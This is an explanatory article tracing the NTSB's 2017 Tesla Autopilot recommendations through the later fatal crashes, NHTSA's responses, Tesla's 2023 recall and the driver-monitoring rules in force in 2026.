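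The NTSB also thought the gaps, which reached almost six minutes on Brown's last trip, were too long. A United Nations regulation for lane-keeping systems, due to take effect in early 2018, would require a warning after 15 seconds with no hands on the wheel and a controlled shutdown after a minute. Even under that rule, a driver could touch the wheel every 15 seconds and spend most of his time reading.

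Cameras offer a more direct measure of a driver's attention than steering-wheel torque. The NTSB cited Super Cruise in the 2018 Cadillac CT6, which uses a small infrared camera on the steering column to track the position of the driver's head. Toyota had put eye tracking into some Lexus cars, and Volvo had announced plans to do the same. Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Audi and Volvo all sold models that, like Tesla's, relied on torque.

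Ford's BlueCruise monitors the driver with a camera, but the NTSB found that it missed glances away from the road and could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. A camera is still better than a torque sensor, which cannot detect where a driver is looking. Nobody knows what Brown was doing before the crash, so it is unclear whether a camera would have saved him.

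### The warnings Brown had received

Tesla's best defense is that both the manual and the car's screen had told Brown to hold the wheel. After the board's meeting, Tesla said it would continue to be "extremely clear" that drivers had to stay attentive. According to Fortune, it also cited an earlier government study in saying that "Autopilot significantly increases safety." Tesla presumably meant NHTSA's 40 percent figure, which does not support the claim.

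Brown's family did not blame the car either. In a statement released by their lawyers the day before the meeting, they wrote that neither Joshua nor the car had detected the truck during "a small window of time" (Landskroner Grieco Merriman, 2017). They said he had studied the car closely, answered other owners' questions at Tesla store gatherings, and stressed in his YouTube videos that it was not autonomous. They also objected to news stories implying that he had ignored the reminders to hold the wheel, because he had responded each time.

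He had, though only for a few seconds at a time. The family's account is more of a problem for the NTSB's finding that his use of Autopilot showed "a lack of understanding of system limitations." Elsewhere in its report, the NTSB was less definite, writing that he either did not know Tesla's guidance or did not heed it. If the family is right, he probably knew the guidance and did not heed it. That strengthens the case against the design, because better instructions would not have helped someone who already knew the guidance.

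Christopher Hart, a member of the board, addressed the same issue in a concurring statement, which Sumwalt joined. Hart supported automation in cars, which he thought could eventually save tens of thousands of lives a year. But he called this crash an example of what happens when companies introduce automation "because we can" without enough thought about the people using it. His main points were:

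- **The manual.** Few owners read it, and those who do may forget it or ignore it. Its advice was also ambiguous, since US-27A is arguably a highway. Owners impressed by their cars may experiment to see how far they can push them.
- **The name.** Airline pilots know that they still have a crucial role when the autopilot is on. Ordinary drivers may conclude from the word "Autopilot" that they don't need to pay attention.
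- **Stopping in a live lane.** If a driver ignores every warning, the car stops where it is, and on a fast road other vehicles may run into it. Hart asked whether carmakers should avoid a system altogether if it has no "graceful exit" when something goes wrong.

Hart gave no figures for how many owners read manuals. Neither that point nor the one about the name seems to fit Brown, if Brown told his viewers that the car was not autonomous. NHTSA had treated the name as outside the scope of its investigation. The remark about enthusiasts testing the limits fits Brown better. He always responded before the warnings led to the car stopping, so the danger of stopping in a live lane played no part in his death, but it matters for anyone trying to make the warnings stricter. In firmware version 8, Tesla disabled Autosteer after repeated warnings, which penalizes a driver who keeps responding late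 but does not stop the car in traffic.

### Why the two agencies disagreed

NHTSA had to decide whether the cars had a defect in the legal sense, which would have allowed it to order a recall. The NTSB's job was to explain one crash and recommend ways to prevent others like it, so it could criticize a design that broke no rule, and that other carmakers shared, without having to defend an order in court.

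NHTSA (2016) set out its legal test for a defect in a September 2016 enforcement bulletin, while its investigation was still open. A defect generally requires a significant number of failures in normal use, including foreseeable misuse, and must create an unreasonable risk. NHTSA looked for such a pattern across all the cars it was investigating and did not find one, whereas the NTSB needed only the Williston crash to reach its conclusions.

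The agencies' different questions only partly explain their disagreement. The NHTSA bulletin's examples of designs that may pose an unreasonable risk include a semi-autonomous system that lets the driver give up control but "fails to adequately account for" foreseeable situations in which an inattentive driver must take it back. The NTSB's criticism of Autopilot was very similar, so NHTSA could have found the same problem under its own test.

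The agencies disagreed about whether Tesla's safeguards were good enough. NHTSA relied on the company's testing and on the stricter warnings in version 8. The NTSB looked at how Brown had actually used the earlier version, and noted that after the update, drivers could still turn on Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. The NTSB had the better evidence on this point, and in 2024, after investigating many more crashes, NHTSA reached a similar conclusion.

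## 2017 to 2026: what became of the recommendations

The NTSB made seven new recommendations in its Williston report. It addressed two to the six carmakers it had identified as having Level 2 systems: Tesla, Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo.

| Number | Addressee | Request | Intended change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-17-37 | US Department of Transportation | Define the data needed to understand what an automated system did in a crash | Investigators could tell whether the driver or the car was in control |
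| H-17-38 | NHTSA | Develop a way to verify that Level 2 systems have safeguards confining them to their ODD | Someone other than the carmaker would check the limits |
| H-17-39 | NHTSA | Use the defined data as a benchmark for new cars, and make it readily available to both agencies | Investigators would depend less on the carmaker |
| H-17-40 | NHTSA | Set a standard format, and require carmakers to report crashes, incidents and miles driven with automation on | Analysts could calculate crash rates |
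| H-17-41 | Six carmakers | Build in safeguards that confine the system to its ODD | Software would enforce what the manual only advised |
| H-17-42 | Six carmakers | Find better ways to sense the driver's engagement and to alert an inattentive driver | Cars would rely less on steering-wheel torque |
| H-17-43 | Two carmakers' associations | Tell members why safeguards on the ODD matter | Companies without Level 2 systems would know before launching one |

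The NTSB also repeated two recommendations from 2013, that NHTSA set standards for radio links between vehicles and that it require these links on all new vehicles, including heavy trucks.

The recommendations were not binding, but the NTSB publicly classifies each one as open or closed and the response to it as acceptable or unacceptable.

### The first replies

Five of the six carmakers told the NTSB what they planned to do. Tesla did not officially respond, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*.

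NHTSA (2018) replied in February for itself and the Department of Transportation. It had asked SAE International to help define the crash data and preferred voluntary recording until the industry agreed on a standard. On mandatory reporting, it promised only to look into whether a standard format was needed, and it did not mention mileage.

NHTSA said it had "no current plans" to develop the verification method that H-17-38 called for. It said it would use its defect powers if it found a dangerous pattern, and it asked the NTSB to close the recommendation as acceptably answered. But a defect investigation usually starts after people have crashed, and the NTSB wanted someone to check the safeguards before then.

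### Delray Beach

On March 1, 2019, in Delray Beach, Florida, another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing truck, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

| | Williston, 2016 | Delray Beach, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4:36 p.m. | 6:17 a.m. |
| Car | 2015 Model S | 2018 Model 3 |
| Speed | 74 mph | 69 mph |
| Truck's path | Turning left from the oncoming side | Crossing from a private driveway on the car's right |
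| Truck driver's error | Failed to yield | Failed to yield, after slowing at a stop sign without stopping |
| Impact | Right side of the trailer | Left side of the trailer, just behind the middle |
| Car driver's reaction | None | None |
| Distance traveled after impact | About 910 feet | About 1,680 feet |
| Deaths | Car driver | Car driver |

The second crash happened before sunrise, so the truck may have been harder to see than the one at Williston. But neither road had limited access, so the restriction the NTSB wanted would have kept Autopilot off both.

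Stricter hands-on warnings would have been a less certain remedy. Tesla had already shortened the warning intervals in 2016, but a driver can fail to notice a truck in far less time than even the shortest interval. At 69 mph, a car covers about 300 feet in three seconds.

The NTSB's probable cause was close to the one for Williston, but it added two contributing factors: Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA's failure to develop the verification method the NTSB had requested in H-17-38.

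The case against NHTSA is less direct than the case against Tesla, because a verification method alone would not have changed the car. NHTSA would have had to apply the method to Autopilot, find the safeguards inadequate and get Tesla to restrict the system, all within about 17 months of the recommendation.

### Mountain View and NHTSA's refusal

In February 2020, the NTSB finished investigating Walter Huang's death in Mountain View, California. According to its report, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, Autopilot had steered his Model X into the paved area between the highway and an exit ramp, where it hit a damaged crash barrier at about 71 mph. Huang did not respond, probably because a game on his phone had distracted him. The crash happened on a limited-access highway, so it was mainly evidence for better driver monitoring, not for tighter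 limits on where Autopilot can be used.

The NTSB used the case to review its earlier recommendations. ISHN's *Tesla crash investigation yields 9 NTSB safety recommendations* reports that the board downgraded Tesla's responses to H-17-41 and H-17-42 from "await response" to "unacceptable response." The board gave the same rating to the government's work on crash data and reporting. CollisionWeek's *NTSB Says Tesla Crash Investigation Demonstrates Limitations of Today's ADAS Systems* (2020) lists insufficient federal oversight of Level 2 systems among the safety issues the board identified.

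In one of its new recommendations, H-20-2, the NTSB asked NHTSA to evaluate whether Autopilot posed an unreasonable risk, given its limitations, foreseeable misuse and drivers' ability to use it outside its operational design domain. In H-20-3 and H-20-4, the board asked NHTSA to work with SAE International to develop performance standards for driver monitoring, and then to make those standards mandatory.

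NHTSA (2020) replied to the NTSB on June 22 that it had "not determined that a defect investigation of Autopilot is warranted" and asked the NTSB to close recommendation H-20-2. It agreed to continue research on driver monitoring.

NHTSA also explained why it would not pursue H-17-38, calling the goal "complex, resource-intensive, potentially impractical." It said that an ODD has many dimensions, that Level 2 systems differ widely and can change with over-the-air updates, and that US law requires safety standards to be objective and practicable. It added that a system confined to mapped public roads would be hard to test on a closed track.

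These are good arguments against a single test covering every system and condition, but much weaker ones against a narrower check. Road type was the condition that mattered at Williston and Delray Beach, and an inspector could check it by trying to activate the system on different kinds of public road. The NTSB had asked for a method of verification, which did not have to become a formal safety standard.

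NHTSA also wrote that driver-assistance systems rely on a fully attentive driver to manage the surrounding conditions. This did not answer the NTSB's objection that Autopilot failed to keep drivers attentive.

### Crash reports without mileage

In mid-2021, NHTSA began requiring carmakers to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems under what it calls a Standing General Order. The order applies if the system was in use within 30 seconds of a crash that met at least one of these criteria:

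- someone died or went to a hospital
- the crash involved a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user
- an airbag deployed
- a vehicle had to be towed away

This was the biggest step toward H-17-40. It gave NHTSA a common reporting format and placed a legal duty to report on carmakers, but it did not require them to report the miles driven with the system on.

Nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports without knowing how many miles were driven on Level 2 systems. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) counted 2,439 reports from Tesla through December 2025, about 85 percent of the total. That would be about 1.2 reported crashes per million miles if Teslas had driven 2 billion miles on Level 2 systems in that period, or about 0.24 if they had driven 10 billion.

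Even with mileage data, the carmakers' figures would not be comparable, because some companies find out about far more of their crashes than others. Tesla learned of 83 percent of its reported incidents through telematics, the data its cars send back to the company. Ford's telematics did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. The company had reported only 35 incidents by the end of 2025, and it learned of one fatal crash from an online forum almost two weeks after it happened. The NTSB concluded that the database probably missed many crashes.

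Some researchers have compared similar cars with and without Level 2 systems. In a 2024 study of certain Nissan and BMW models, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found no reduction in crash rates from adding Level 2 automation to crash-avoidance features. This is better evidence about Level 2 than a count of crash reports, but the study did not include Teslas.

### The October 2021 letter

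NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy wrote to Elon Musk on October 25, 2021. Jalopnik's *Are The Feds Actually Thinking About Regulating Tesla?* quotes her reminder that the NTSB had sent Tesla recommendations H-17-41 and H-17-42 on September 28, 2017.

Tesla had meanwhile begun letting more owners request a trial version of "Full Self-Driving," a driver-assistance package that also operates on city streets. Homendy objected that it was doing so before fixing "the very design shortcomings" involved in the earlier fatal crashes, Insurance Journal reported. Crossing traffic is constant on city streets, so Tesla was moving away from the restriction the NTSB wanted.

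By then NHTSA, which could compel Tesla to act, was investigating how Autopilot responded to emergency vehicles parked on highways. PBS's *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* reported that Tesla had sent NHTSA a partial response and wanted to keep it confidential.

### NHTSA's second Autopilot investigation

NHTSA upgraded that probe to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, on June 8, 2022, a more advanced stage than the 2016 probe reached. The agency examined whether Autopilot made it harder for drivers to supervise the car effectively, and the analysis eventually covered 2,031,220 vehicles.

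NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) gives the results. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 30, 2023, and set aside 489 of them. In those, the data were insufficient, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated to the investigation. The other 467 fell into three groups:

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
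| The car left the road in low-traction conditions, such as on a wet surface | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver inadvertently disengaged Autosteer | 111 |

The 211 frontal collisions most resemble the Williston crash. NHTSA also identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse had apparently played a role. It concluded that Autopilot's controls "did not sufficiently ensure driver attention and appropriate use," and that the system's capabilities gave drivers more confidence than its safeguards justified.

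NHTSA had also considered foreseeable misuse in 2017, but had accepted Tesla's safeguards. This time it had evidence from hundreds of crashes, tests of the cars, and comparisons with other manufacturers' systems. The crash counts are good evidence that the safeguards often failed to keep drivers attentive. They do not establish that Autopilot was more dangerous than ordinary driving, because they don't account for miles driven.

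On December 12, 2023, Tesla filed a recall, 23V838, for every model it had produced with Autopilot. The company acknowledged that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was meant to make warnings more effective and reduce confusion about which mode the car was in.

The recall partly addressed H-17-42, since it was supposed to improve how Autopilot alerted drivers. It did much less to address H-17-41, because it did not confine Autopilot to limited-access roads. The investigation fulfilled the NTSB's request in H-20-2, almost two years after NHTSA had said a defect investigation was not warranted.

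NHTSA closed EA22-002 on April 25, 2024, and at the same time opened a review, RQ24009, of whether the recall had worked, including whether the new warnings keep drivers more attentive than the old ones did. The agency does not seem to have published a result.

### Ford and the limits of better safeguards

Ford was not among the six carmakers that received the NTSB's recommendations in 2017, because it did not yet sell a Level 2 system. By 2024, its BlueCruise had much of what the NTSB wanted from the six. The hands-free mode worked only on designated highways, and a camera monitored the driver's face. Ford restricted the hands-on mode less, letting drivers use it on most roads with suitable lane markings.

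The two fatal BlueCruise crashes that year killed three people, and both happened in hands-free mode. In San Antonio, the driver looked at the road for a total of one second in the last five before the crash, in three glances of 0.4 seconds or less. Each glance reset the countdown to a warning, and even a camera is not much help if the software accepts such a brief sign of attention. Brown had kept Autopilot running in a similar way, by briefly touching the wheel.

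These two crashes are evidence that the 2017 safeguards are not enough by themselves. The safeguards may still be useful, since two crashes are too few to tell how many others the camera or the road restriction prevented.

The NTSB responded with six new recommendations, sent out on April 14 (NTSB, 2026). It asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring that adds up repeated short glances away from the road and can distinguish watching the road from looking at a phone in the same line of sight. It also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on designing Level 2 systems, and asked Ford to improve BlueCruise. Ford promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration," the journalist David Shepardson reported. NHTSA, which had three BlueCruise investigations pending, said it would review the recommendations.

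### The position in late 2026

In its BlueCruise report, the NTSB closed three of the seven Williston recommendations, gave all three an unacceptable grade, and marked them "superseded," meaning that new recommendations had replaced them. The table draws on that report and the NTSB's overview page, *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

| Recommendation | Latest published position |
|---|---|
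| H-17-37, crash data defined | Closed in 2026, unacceptable action/superseded |
| H-17-38, verification of ODD limits | No closure listed; NHTSA declined in 2018 and 2020 |
| H-17-39, crash data in new cars | Closed in 2026, unacceptable action/superseded |
| H-17-40, crashes and miles reported | Closed in 2026, unacceptable action/superseded |
| H-17-41, ODD limits in cars | No closure listed; Tesla's response graded unacceptable in 2020 |
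| H-17-42, better engagement sensing | Open; acceptable for five carmakers, unacceptable for one |
| H-17-43, notice to associations | Apparently closed on September 15, 2024 |

The NTSB did not name the carmaker with the unacceptable grade on H-17-42, but it is almost certainly Tesla. Tesla has nonetheless changed its driver monitoring since 2016. In 2021, it began using a camera above the rear-view mirror in some of its cars to detect inattentive drivers. But NHTSA, using crash data up to August 2023, found the same pattern of crashes across all Tesla models and hardware versions.

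The replacements for the three closed recommendations would require cars to record how their Level 2 systems were operating and to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes. None would require mileage data, so the NTSB has dropped the part of H-17-40 that would have let analysts calculate crash rates, although neither NHTSA nor the carmakers ever provided that data.

US rules have changed little on these points. In December 2024, NHTSA required standard crash recorders to cover the 20 seconds before a crash, up from 5, but did not require any data on automation. The agency had planned to consider adding such data but dropped the plan in 2025. When the NTSB published its BlueCruise report in March 2026, the United States still had no performance standard for driver monitoring in Level 2 cars.

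European rules are stricter. Since July 2024, all new passenger cars in the European Union have needed recorders that capture the state of their safety and accident-avoidance systems before a crash. Distraction warnings based on the driver's gaze became mandatory for new models in 2024 and were due to become mandatory for all new vehicles from July 2026. United Nations Regulation No. 171, which took effect in September 2024, requires driver-assistance systems like Autopilot to monitor the driver's engagement, but the United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations.

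NHTSA has made automatic emergency braking mandatory for new light vehicles, most of which must comply by September 2029. The cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, and at least begin braking at speeds up to about 90 mph. But apart from the pedestrian tests, every required test involves a vehicle ahead in the same lane that is stopped, moving slowly or braking. A new car could meet the standard and still fail to brake for a truck crossing its path, as Brown's Tesla did.
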